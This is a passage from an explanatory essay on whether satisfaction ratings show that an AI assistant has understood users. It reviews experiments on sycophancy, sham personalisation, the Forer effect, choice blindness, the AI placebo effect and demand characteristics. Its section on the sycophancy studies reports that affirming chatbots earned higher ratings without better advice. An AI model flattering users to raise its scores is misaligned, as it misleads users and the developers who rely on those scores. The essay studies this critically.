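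Hsu and colleagues ran follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users, who saw their own feeds, and again found little difference in average satisfaction. They suggest that the slider in the original study was useful after all, because that study showed ten posts at a time and moving the slider, even at random, gave people more to read. The newer feed loaded more tweets as people scrolled, so they could find more to read without the slider. If they are right, part of the original one-point rise reflected a real improvement in the product.

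Related work on choice supports the same conclusion. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to win unless it really did improve their odds. Psychologists had long believed that even a choice between identical options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, would have this effect. The results suggest that an empty choice is not a dependable way to please people. Unlike a slider, though, a chat assistant can give a sign that it has taken in what the user wants, for example by repeating the tenant's worries about noise in its own words.

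### Who wrote the reply, and who the reader thinks wrote it

Relationship researchers call the sense that another person understands, values and cares about you *perceived partner responsiveness*. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) tested whether software can produce something like it. Participants described a difficult situation in their lives, then received a reply written by either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The replies were roughly matched in length. The researchers separately varied whether the reply was labeled as human or AI, so some people read an AI's reply labeled as human, and others read a human's reply labeled as AI.

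The Korean course page *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, whose title means "experiment and statistical analysis practice", reruns the analysis on the published data from 455 people. It gives these averages, all out of 7:

| | I felt heard | The reply was accurate | The responder understood me |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the reply | 5.74 | 5.92 | 5.79 |
| A person wrote it | 5.17 | 5.24 | 5.07 |
| Label named an AI | 5.13 | 5.44 | 5.09 |
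| Label named a person | 5.81 | 5.75 | 5.80 |

The last two rows matter most for satisfaction scores. Naming an AI as the writer lowered ratings of the responder's understanding by 0.7 points, even though a label cannot change how well a reply fits the reader's situation. Those ratings fell about as much when a person wrote the reply instead of an AI. The label also changed ratings of "the reply was accurate" by 0.3 points, though that item seems to be only about the text. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* similarly reports that readers judged medical advice less empathic and less reliable under an AI label than under a human one, though no harder to understand.

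The top two rows give more support to the ratings. Participants had rated the strength of six emotions in their situation, such as fear and anger, and the AI guessed those ratings more accurately than the human responders did. People who received AI replies may therefore have felt better understood partly because the AI had understood their emotions better. The human responders, though, were untrained strangers rather than friends or counsellors. Outside raters also found that the AI kept to emotional support while people offered more practical suggestions, so the replies differed in approach as well as accuracy.

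In this experiment, answers to the same question changed with both a probable difference in understanding and a label that did not affect understanding. The two effects were similar in size. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* points out that people with correctly labelled replies felt equally heard by AI and by humans. A company that surveyed only those people would see no difference and would miss both effects. Results would also vary with the audience, because the AI label did less harm among people who already liked AI, according to USC (2024), the researchers' university.

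The questionnaire's "feeling heard" score averages six answers, on whether the reply made the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. Feeling validated or affirmed is at least partly a matter of approval, so a reply could raise the score by taking the person's side without showing a better grasp of the situation.

### Acknowledgement and learning in the same app

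*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared acknowledgement with learning more directly. For four weeks, an app sent people a daily message to encourage exercise. Each message used one of four techniques: asking them to review their progress, describing the benefits of exercise, warning about inactivity, or comparing them with others. Before each message, people answered short questions about their state of mind and wrote a few words about their day. Afterwards they rated the message's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

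Each day, the app randomly picked one of five methods for producing its messages. In the first, a *contextual bandit* chose a technique and the app sent a fixed text written by psychologists. A contextual bandit is a program that tries different options and gradually favours those that earn better ratings in similar circumstances. In the second, the bandit chose the technique and a language model wrote the message, using what the person had just said. In the third, the language model both chose the technique and wrote the message. The other two were variants of these methods.

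People found the language model's messages substantially more helpful than the fixed texts. Adding the bandit, a program that learned from ratings which technique to use, did not raise the helpfulness ratings further. Giving the language model the person's earlier messages and ratings did not raise helpfulness ratings significantly either. Hofer and colleagues conclude from the ratings and from interviews with nine participants that messages seemed helpful when they acknowledged what the person had written.

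This result is suggestive for satisfaction scores, but the bandit was a weak example of a learned objective. It pooled everyone's ratings instead of learning each person's preferences, and it had only four techniques to choose from, so it may have had little to learn. It may also have had too little data, since 54 people took part and only 28 completed the final questionnaire. The language model's messages were also more varied than the fixed texts and could respond to facts. If someone has mentioned a sore knee, a message that takes it into account is more useful as well as more attentive.

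### An AI that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on this question. Its five studies, all registered in advance, included 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations about personal problems. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm users beyond what the facts or their interests warrant. In these experiments it meant actively affirming the user's views and reasoning.

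The researchers built all their systems from the same version of GPT-4o. The affirming system had instructions to support the user's view. The neutral one took no side, and a second pass through the model removed any remaining affirming language. Two of the studies added a challenging system, which looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. All the systems had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, so the affirming one had no instruction to be warmer or chattier.

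In the first study, 228 people rated how much they would want different kinds of support in a conversation about their problem. Those asked about a close friend or relative wanted much more emotional support (understanding and care) and esteem support (validation and recognition of one's strengths) than those asked about an AI. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much informational support (practical advice and new perspectives) they wanted.

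The second study had 391 people discuss their problem with the affirming or the neutral system and then rate the support they had received. The results use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, *d* also gives the chance that a randomly chosen user of the affirming system gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one:

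| Kind of support | *d* | Chance that the affirming system's user rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Esteem | 0.73 | 70% |
| Emotional | 0.54 | 65% |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.39 | 61% |
| Informational | 0.07 | 52% |

People did not think the affirming system had given them noticeably better information. They could tell good advice from a good feeling, at least when asked about each separately. A single rating of overall satisfaction would have combined the two. The informational rating is still only the users' opinion, so it does not show whether the advice was equally good. Separate experiments test whether agreement makes answers less accurate.

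The fourth study lasted three weeks. It assigned 1,364 people to one of the three systems or to a group with no AI, and those with a system had twelve conversations with it. Users of the affirming system consistently felt better understood than the others and found the conversations more helpful. Their sense of being understood also grew over the three weeks, even though the software erased the chat history after every conversation, so the system started each new one with no information about them.

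The system had no memory of earlier sessions, so this rise could not have come from it learning about its users. Its users may have learned to describe their problems in ways that got more relevant replies, which would fit with the smaller rise among users of the neutral system. They may also just have grown used to their chatbot. A general increase in generosity is less likely, because other ratings, such as mood after the conversation, stayed flat or fell slightly. If the product had had a memory, a developer who saw the same rise would naturally have credited the memory.

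Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether feeling understood by the AI brought the benefits that usually come with being understood by other people. It did not make users more open to the possibility that they were wrong, or make them feel better understood by the people around them. Cronbach and Meehl would have counted this as evidence about what the ratings measure, since a measure of being understood should correlate with those benefits. But three weeks may be too short for the benefits to appear, and the comparison was with another AI that people also found fairly understanding.

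The same study gives an unexpected example of how satisfaction depends on what people compare things with. Users of the affirming system rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, and their friends were presumably as good company as before, but the comparison had changed. Users of the neutral system felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI, while the gap was only 0.13 points for users of the affirming system. The researchers' statistical analysis attributed 41 per cent of the fall in social satisfaction to this narrower gap. The third study found a related effect after one conversation, when people who had used the affirming system expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

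In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three systems, without being told which was which, and then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The affirming system received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that the system they chose had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

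Developers often trust a choice more than a rating because the person has to give something up. The choice here probably shows what people wanted from the next few minutes. It does not show that the affirming system better understood what they wanted for their careers or marriages, and the people who chose it did not claim that it did. Choices also depend on the options available. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, people rated AI's empathy above a person's but preferred to get empathy from a person when given the choice.

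A sentence such as "That sounds exhausting, and you were right to say no" both acknowledges a feeling and endorses a decision. The pass that removed affirming language from the neutral system may therefore have removed some acknowledgement too, which limits all the comparisons between the affirming and neutral systems. The experiments show that people gave better ratings to a system that had no more information about them, but not how much of the difference came from feeling heard and how much from being told they were right.

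### When feeling heard is part of the objective

A defender of satisfaction scores can accept all these results and still object that feeling heard is a benefit, not a source of error. Some people use a system partly to be heard. *GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes an AI coach that asks university students what they value before helping them set goals, then returns to those values when they run into difficulty. The questions themselves help a student who wants to think through competing priorities. If a high score reflects that help, it reflects part of what the student wanted.

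Questions can also improve fit. The flat-finding assistant still has the tenant's weights for quiet and light swapped. Suppose it asks the tenant to choose between two flats that both score 6 out of 10 for commute. One scores 9 for quiet and 3 for light, and the other 3 for quiet and 9 for light. The tenant's true weights give the quiet flat 7.5 and the bright one 4.5, while the assistant's weights reverse those scores. With β at 1, the tenant has a 95 per cent chance of choosing the quiet flat under the true weights and a 5 per cent chance under the assistant's. Choosing the quiet flat therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the true weights by about 20.

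A question about Mill Street and High Street would not change those odds, but it could make the tenant feel just as consulted. So if satisfaction rises after the assistant starts asking questions, the assistant may have learned something, or the tenant may just enjoy being asked. That enjoyment may also have made the same flats look better.

Different evidence would support each of these explanations. If the assistant has learned something, it should become better at predicting choices the tenant has made but not shown it. A sham version that asks the same questions but discards the answers should not show this improvement. If the tenant values being consulted for its own sake, they should still prefer an assistant that asks questions, even when they know a silent one would recommend the same flats. They should also rate the service higher, but not the flats. If feeling heard has biased their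 judgement, they should rate the same flats higher after being asked questions, even when the assistant has not used the answers. An experiment can test these predictions by separately varying whether the assistant asks questions and how well the flats suit the tenant.

Researchers can tell people afterwards how the system worked and ask them to rate it again, but a changed rating is hard to interpret. The people Hofer and colleagues interviewed ranked ten messages, learned how the app had produced each one, and ranked them again. Hofer and colleagues report that the explanation could shift preferences regardless of how effective the messages had seemed. People who change their rankings may be correcting a mistake about how well the system understood them, or they may be marking a message down because they now know that a machine wrote it, as the readers of the labelled replies did.

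## How highly do people rate a system that has learned nothing about them?

To find out how much of a rating depends on learning, researchers can have people rate a system that has learned nothing about them. In a *sham condition*, the system appears to learn from the user but does not use their answers. It serves the same purpose as a placebo in a medical trial, since any score it gets must come from something other than learning. The sliders that secretly shuffled a social media feed were a simple sham, and other experiments have imitated a whole personalised service.

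### A mental-health app with random recommendations

In *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps*, Pieritz, Khwaja and colleagues (2021) used a commercial app with 102 activities for reducing stress, such as relaxation recordings, journals and games. They told four groups of users that the app would recommend activities to suit their personality. Two groups filled in a 20-question personality test. The other two chose at least four kinds of phone data, such as location or step counts, from which the app would supposedly work out their personality. In fact, the researchers collected no phone data and did not use the test answers.

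The two groups in each pair also got different amounts of guidance. One received a daily email recommending one of the app's most popular activities. The other received only a reminder to use the app, where the home screen suggested random activities. A fifth group, the control, answered an unrelated questionnaire, got the plain reminders and heard nothing about personalisation.

After a week, 218 people rated the statement "I believe that activities were personalised for me" from 1 to 7. The 177 who had heard the false story agreed with it significantly more than the 41 in the control group. The published test statistic implies a 62 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person who had heard the story gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the control group, counting ties as half. If the story had no effect, the chance would be 50 per cent.

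That is a moderate effect, and part of it may not reflect a false impression of fit. Some people may have just repeated what the researchers told them. Half of the sham users also got a daily email suggesting a specific activity, which nobody in the control group got, and a daily suggestion may feel personal whatever users are told about how it was chosen.

Users could also give each activity a thumbs up or thumbs down. The typical user who got emailed recommendations gave a thumbs up to 85 per cent of the activities they rated, and the typical user who got only reminders gave a thumbs up to all of them. These are very high scores for an app that knew nothing about its users, but Pieritz and colleagues do not compare them with the control group's, so the false story may not have raised them. The activities may have been good, since an earlier trial had found that the app improved well-being,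 and popular activities suit many people. Users who disliked the app could also leave before the end. Of the 700 who signed up, 353 installed it and 218 finished.

A system can suit people quite well without learning anything about them. If a flat-finding assistant recommended the most popular flat in the city to everyone, many tenants would be pleased, and their ratings would reflect their honest opinions of the flat. But those ratings would not be evidence that the assistant had worked out what each tenant wanted.

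### One profile for thirty-nine people

Some psychologists made this mistake long before recommender systems existed, checking a personality test by asking the person who took it whether the results were right. Forer (1949) called this "personal validation" in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*. He gave his 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later handed each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

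On a scale from 0 to 5, the students gave the sketch an average of 4.3 for how well it described them. All but one gave the questionnaire a 4 or a 5 as a way of revealing personality.

The students were right about the statements. Most people are sometimes critical of themselves, and 38 of the 39 marked that statement as true. Forer objected that a statement true of nearly everyone cannot show that a test has detected anything specific to one person. The tenant's preference for Mill Street had the same weakness. If the assistant told the tenant, "You want a home where you can relax, at a fair price," the tenant would agree whatever the weights were.

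The students were more discriminating when they judged one statement at a time. They accepted 10.2 of the 13 on average, and only 12 students agreed that some of their aspirations were "pretty unrealistic". Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the whole sketch higher, but their ratings of the questionnaire had no significant relationship with the number of statements they accepted. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4.

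Forer concluded that overall evaluations are more likely to mislead than judgements of specific statements. This is plausible, although nearly all the ratings of the questionnaire were 4 or 5, so any relationship would have been hard to detect. The students were also rating their own teacher's test. If Forer is right, "How satisfied are you with the assistant?" is a worse question than "Is it true that you would give up light for quiet?", because the tenant could answer no to the second and still give a high rating on the first.

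Three weeks later, after the class had learned about the trick, Forer asked the students to write down the ratings they had given. Of the 16 present who had given the sketch a 5, half remembered a lower rating. Researchers who reveal a sham therefore can't rely on participants to remember what they thought before.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

Developers sometimes ask users to explain a rating, hoping that a detailed reason will show whether the system understood them. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) gives grounds for caution. The researchers showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times per person, the experimenter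 used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

People noticed the swap straight away in 46 of 354 cases, or 13 per cent. Including cases where people said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was at most 26 per cent. Swaps were no easier to catch when the two faces looked less alike.

The people who missed a swap explained why they preferred the face in their hand. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, which could not have been reasons for the original choice. Others described the face the person had actually picked, for example by praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn, so the original preference sometimes survived even when the person missed the swap. Johansson later told the British Psychological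 Society that interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants were just afraid to speak up.

Choices between photographs of strangers matter little, but the effect also occurs with things people buy. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, tested it with jams and teas. People detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

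These experiments did not collect satisfaction scores, but they are relevant to what a score can prove. In each swapped trial, a person got the opposite of what they had just asked for, and most people accepted and defended it. People might do the same with a system that had learned their preference backwards. If the tenant picks a quiet flat from a list and the assistant, with its swapped weights, books a viewing of a bright one, the tenant might praise the big windows. The original choice would be better evidence of what the tenant wanted than the praise, because the tenant made it before the assistant's mistake could affect it.

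### Believing in an AI that isn't there

People who expect a system to help may feel helped. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, using word puzzles in which people put scrambled letters in order. The difficulty never adjusted for anyone, but they told some participants that an AI would watch them through a webcam, estimate their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions, and adjust the difficulty to help them do their best. They told others that the difficulty would depend on how many mistakes they made, and the rest that it would not adjust.

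In the first experiment, with 255 people after exclusions, those who believed the puzzles responded to their mistakes expected to do better than the control group, and afterwards thought they had. The webcam story had no clear effect on either rating. Both stories still convinced people that the puzzles had adapted to them. This is surprising for the mistakes story, because anyone could have checked it by watching whether the next puzzle got easier after an error.

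In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, so they could compare the two directly. This time the story had a clear effect. Participants expected to solve about three more puzzles with the AI, and they still rated their performance with it higher afterward.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, then tried to remove the effect by lowering expectations. They attached electrodes to participants' fingers and asked them to identify which of two letters had flashed up for a twentieth of a second. They told half the participants that an AI would set the pace to improve their performance and reduce their stress. They told the other half that the AI was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. Everyone did the task once with the AI supposedly on and once with it off, but there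 was no AI in either case.

The warning made little difference. Both groups thought they would do better with the AI on, and on average they still thought so afterwards. The table shows estimates of the number of correct answers as percentages. The estimates for the word puzzles come from before the task, and those for the letters combine estimates from before and after it.

| Task | Own estimate, "AI" on | Own estimate, no AI | Actual result, "AI" on | Actual result, no AI |
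|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles (Kosch and colleagues) | 61% | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Letters (Kloft and colleagues) | 71% | 65% | 90% | 89% |

Believing the AI was on raised people's estimates by six to eight points and their results by at most one point. In the puzzle experiment, results did not detectably improve. People who expected more from the AI gained more when they thought it was on, but their expectations were not assigned, so the correlation does not show that expectation caused the gain.

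In the letter experiment, people were slightly more accurate with the AI supposedly on, and about 7 milliseconds faster on responses that took roughly 600. Kloft and colleagues fitted a model of decision-making in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to answer, and estimated that people gathered it faster when they thought the AI was on. If that is right, the sham AI had a real but tiny benefit. However, only 27 of the 64 participants said at the end that they had fully believed in the AI, and those who had doubted it improved just as much, which fits poorly with this explanation.

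The participants also filled in a standard usability questionnaire, on which the average system scores about 68 out of 100. The nonexistent AI scored 67.7 among people who had heard good things about it and 64.6 among people who had heard bad things. As in Forer's class, people answered more specific questions less favorably. On average, they were neutral about whether the AI had improved their performance and slightly disagreed that it had improved their cognitive abilities.

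Some of those who heard the warning may not have taken it in. In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues gave 90 people the negative description and made half of them pass a comprehension test before continuing. Those who had to pass the test expected less from the AI than the others did, and no longer thought they would get more answers right with it. But they still expected to be faster and to perform better overall. Telling users not to expect much will therefore probably reduce this bias but not eliminate it.

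### "This one uses my new player"

The participants in these experiments may have believed what they said, or they may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Cues that the psychologist Martin Orne named "demand characteristics" make the second more likely. *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) summarises his work and lists among these cues rumours about the study, its instructions, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Participants often share the experimenter's hope that the study will succeed, and try to help by giving the "right" results. A few resent the experimenter and do the opposite. Removing the obvious cues does not solve the problem, because people then guess the hypothesis and act on their guess.

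Dell and colleagues measured how much such cues can shift a preference between two pieces of technology. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, 200 of them students at an elite scientific institute and 250 of them auto rickshaw drivers. The interviewer played the same 21-second music video on two identical phones and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. She introduced one phone by saying "this phone uses my new player".

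There were two interviewers, both women and graduate students. One was a white foreigner who spoke English and needed a translator with the drivers. The other was Indian and had grown up in the neighbourhood. In a further experiment, one of the videos was visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate, and the interviewer either said that it was hers or gave no hint. Each row below covers 50 men:

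| Men interviewed | Interviewer | Preferred "her" video | Preferred the other | Looked the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Identical videos* | | | | |
| Drivers | Foreign, with translator | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Students | Foreign | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Students | Local | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| *"Her" video visibly worse* | | | | |
| Drivers | Foreign, with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
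| Drivers | Local | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Students | Foreign | 10 | 38 | 2 |

When the interviewer did not link herself to either video, only 4 of 50 drivers and 1 of 50 students preferred the worse one. When the foreign interviewer used one short phrase to link herself to the worse video, 27 drivers and 10 students preferred it. Across all the interviews with identical videos, the men who had a preference chose the interviewer's video two and a half times as often as the other.

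The drivers favoured the foreign interviewer's video more strongly than the local one's. Her higher social status may explain this, but a translator was always present when she interviewed drivers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of status from the pressure of a larger audience.

The men also gave reasons. One student who had watched two identical videos said the interviewer's phone had a better frame rate and reduced blur. Dell and colleagues came to think many participants had really perceived a difference rather than just being polite. That would fit the explanations people gave for faces they had not chosen, but an interview cannot confirm this, since a polite person can also invent a convincing reason.

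Which explanation is right matters little for a satisfaction score, because in both cases the rating goes up because of who is asking. A team that tests its own assistant on users is in the same position as the interviewer with her new player. The invitation, consent form and introduction usually reveal who made the system and which version is new, and the person collecting the ratings may be visibly hoping for good ones. A developer who explains that the assistant "learns what you want" also creates the kind of expectation that raised people's ratings of an AI that did not exist.

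Some precautions help. The drivers of the simulated car did not know which of the three methods was the researchers' own, so a wish to please could have raised the ratings of all three but could not have favoured that one. Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to distance themselves from any particular design, to ask for facts more than opinions, and to check the answers against other data. A thumbs up in a live product probably involves less pressure to please, because the user is not facing anyone, but the Bangalore study did not test this.

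### Ratings that rise with or without personalisation

Researchers can remove the learning, as in a sham experiment, and check whether people's ratings stay high, or they can add real personal information and check whether ratings rise. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) used the second approach with 992 people, who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, and another's received a description of the person based on a long survey about their life, habits and personality. The control group's chatbot had no information about them and started afresh each day. The researchers had presented the survey as an eligibility check, so the control group had no obvious reason to think the chatbot had seen their answers.

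In all three groups, people's ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points per session, and their sense of closeness to it rose by 0.15. None of these ratings started significantly higher or rose significantly faster with either kind of personalisation. Crediting a memory feature for the rise would therefore have been a mistake, as it would have been with the affirming chatbot that kept no history.

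People noticed the personalisation. When the researchers asked directly, at the end, whether the chatbot had known them and adapted to them, the two personalised groups gave higher ratings than the control group, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. The ratings of competence and usefulness had not shown this difference.

However, the summaries and descriptions may not have improved the chatbot's advice, in which case the flat ratings were accurate. Akbulut and colleagues did not independently measure how well the advice suited each person, so we can't conclude from their results that ratings fail to reflect fit. The results do show that scores can rise for a week without the chatbot learning anything about the user. Daily changes of topic and growing familiarity with the chatbot may have contributed to the rise.

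In the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. The group with summaries cannot have been reacting to what the chatbot remembered, because there was no earlier conversation to summarise. But their chatbot already had instructions to personalise its replies, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may explain the difference. Trying to sound personal without any information may put people off, which would make it harder for a sham to get a high score.

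### When people notice

Shams do not fool everyone. Three quarters of the students in Bangalore still chose the better video when the interviewer said the worse one was hers, and some people noticed the swapped faces at once. People should detect a sham more easily when they know what a good result looks like. Pieritz and colleagues make this point about their own app, noting that most people can tell whether a film recommendation suits their taste, but few know what a stress exercise chosen for their personality would be like. Their sham may have worked partly because people had so little to check it against, and the same could be true of Forer's vague statements.

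Flattery may matter too. According to DW's *The psychology behind why we believe in horoscopes*, people tend to accept positive statements about themselves and reject negative ones, so students might have rejected a harsher sketch. Forer's results only partly support this, because 35 of his 39 students agreed that they were "worrisome and insecure inside".

Most of the tasks also had low stakes, and most of the experiments lasted less than an hour and a half. People had little to lose by accepting the wrong photograph, preferring the wrong phone or misjudging how many puzzles they had solved. A tenant about to sign a year's lease has more reason to look closely, and one who moves into a bright, noisy flat will notice the noise on the first night.

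High expectations can also lower ratings. Kosch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read good or bad reviews of a computer game before playing it. Good reviews raised the ratings of games that lived up to them, but players who had read good reviews judged a game more harshly when it was not enjoyable. An assistant presented as understanding the tenant may get a higher score on the day it recommends the flat and a lower one a month later, even though its weights have not changed.

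## Does the work of teaching a system raise the score it gets?

The flat-finding assistant needs the tenant to do some work, such as answering questions, ranking flats and correcting bad suggestions. Consumer research suggests that this work could itself make the tenant think more highly of the assistant. People tend to value a thing more when they have put work into making it, which is called the *IKEA effect* after the furniture company whose customers assemble what they buy.

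### Boxes, origami and Lego

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, named the effect and measured it with real purchases. In their first experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain storage box or inspected one that was already assembled, then bid on it. A randomly drawn price decided whether each bid succeeded, which gave students a reason to bid what the box was worth to them. Builders bid $0.78 on average, and the others bid $0.48. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.81 out of 7, compared with 2.50 for the others. The boxes were identical and could not be customized, so a better match with the builders' tastes cannot explain the difference.

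The second experiment used origami frogs and cranes. Students who had folded one bid $0.23 for it, while other students bid $0.05 for the same piece. Pieces folded by experts drew bids of $0.27. The folders do not seem to have knowingly bid more out of sentiment. A further group of 14 students bid $0.19 for their own cranes and guessed that other students would bid $0.21. If teaching an assistant has a similar effect, the tenant could sincerely overrate it, and asking for an honest answer would not help.

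Another 118 students worked in pairs with small Lego sets, then bid for their own set and their partner's:

| What the students did | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received the sets already built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built the sets | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built the sets and took them apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who built their sets and left them standing bid clearly more for their own. In a final experiment with 39 people, those who finished a storage box bid $1.46, while those who had to stop two steps before the end bid $0.59. Norton and colleagues conclude that work raises value only when the task is completed. However, these experiments changed the product as well as the work, and a half-built box may be worth less to anyone. Norton and colleagues reply that buyers could have finished the box with little effort.

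### Why work might raise value

One explanation is *effort justification*, in which people raise their opinion of something to make sense of the effort they put into it. *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) describes a 1959 experiment in which women had to pass an initiation before joining a discussion group. The more embarrassing the initiation, the higher they rated the same dull discussion. Finishing a task may also make people feel competent, and they may transfer some of that good feeling to the object. Or they may feel that they own what they have made, and people generally put a higher price on things they own.

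Norton and colleagues favour a combination of effort and competence as the explanation. Students who dismantled their Lego had handled it for longer than those who only built it, yet they bid less, which the researchers note is hard to explain by ownership or touch. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth, 2017) found the basic effect again, but its results pointed to a feeling of ownership as the explanation. Pelled cites later researchers who dispute this. Her own review covers 55 studies with 5,454 participants. The results ranged from strong support to no effect, although most of the studies had similar designs.

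Each explanation could account for a higher score even if the assistant's weights are wrong, but they imply different patterns. If people justify their effort, the assistant should score higher after asking twenty questions than after ten. If they enjoy feeling competent, the score should rise only when the teaching seems to have worked, for instance when the assistant announces that the tenant's profile is complete. A feeling of ownership should be strongest when the tenant can edit the profile.

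### Small adjustments to a forecast

People also like contributing to a result when somebody else has done most of the work. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how well school students had done on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

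The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second study with 816 people, 47 per cent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could, 71 per cent chose it with a limit of 10 percentiles, 71 per cent with a limit of 5, and 68 per cent with a limit of 2. People who could adjust the forecasts were more accurate in both studies, but only because more of them used the model, which was better than their own judgement.

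The third study separated satisfaction from that advantage by assigning 818 people to a method instead of letting them choose. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process than those who could not, and about equally satisfied whether they could adjust by up to 10 percentiles or without limit. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen person who could make adjustments had about a 65 per cent chance of giving a higher satisfaction rating than a randomly chosen person who could not. For confidence that the process had performed well, the chance was only 53 or 54 per cent, which is not clearly different from 50 per cent.

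The adjustments did not improve accuracy. In the first round, limited adjustments left the forecasts about as accurate as the model's own, and unlimited adjustments made them significantly worse. Satisfaction still rose, even in the group whose forecasts got worse. Participants rated their satisfaction before they learned how accurate their forecasts were.

People who could adjust the forecasts may have been more satisfied partly because they had something to do, and not only because they had control. The others just looked at one forecast after another. The adjustments also affected the outcome, unlike the useless sliders on social media feeds, which barely changed satisfaction in the larger experiment.

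### Does this carry over to teaching a system?

People who assembled boxes were not teaching a system, and the forecasting model did not learn from people's adjustments, so we can only infer that answering an assistant's questions would have the same effect. *Why it is worth making an effort with GenAI* (2025) makes a similar inference when it suggests that AI tools could use the IKEA effect to reward students for working harder, but it does not test this proposal.

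More direct tests give little support to the inference. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan had people give feedback to a simulated system that detected objects in images. Giving feedback lowered their trust in the system and their estimates of its accuracy, even when the system improved in response.

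The same researchers extended this experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). They showed 107 people three rounds of images in which a system had supposedly marked every human face. Some people only said whether the marks on each image were right, while others also corrected mistakes by drawing and deleting boxes. The researchers told half the participants that the system would learn from their answers between rounds, and added a 45-second pause for the supposed update. The system was actually right 80 per cent of the time in every round, regardless of the participants' feedback.

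People who corrected the mistakes thought the system had changed for the worse, compared with people who only pointed them out. The two groups did not clearly differ in their trust or their estimates of its accuracy, although the paper's abstract reports that both were lower among people who made corrections. Believing that the system was learning had no detectable effect on any of the ratings. The researchers suspect that correcting a mistake makes it easier to remember. A tenant who has to reject a string of noisy flats might remember the assistant mainly for its errors.

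What a tenant wants is a matter of taste, unlike whether a picture contains a face, so two further experiments used a more subjective task. A system classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced its decision. Some participants could replace those words with ones they thought more relevant. This extra work neither lowered nor raised people's opinion of the system. Participants in every group thought the system had become more accurate, although its accuracy had not changed. Even those who gave no feedback thought so, so the work of teaching cannot explain the impression.

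*User Effort vs. Accuracy in Rating-based Elicitation* (Cremonesi, Garzotto and Turrin, 2012) describes an earlier study of film recommendations whose results look more like the IKEA effect. The study compared users who chose which films to rate with users who rated films the system had picked. Choosing took twice as long. Those who chose their films and finished felt that the system understood their taste best and did not mind the extra effort, although both methods gave the system an accurate picture of its users. But 8 to 10 per cent fewer people finished when they had to choose the films. Those who found the task tiresome were probably the most likely to leave, in which case their opinions would be missing from the satisfaction ratings.

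### The burden of answering questions

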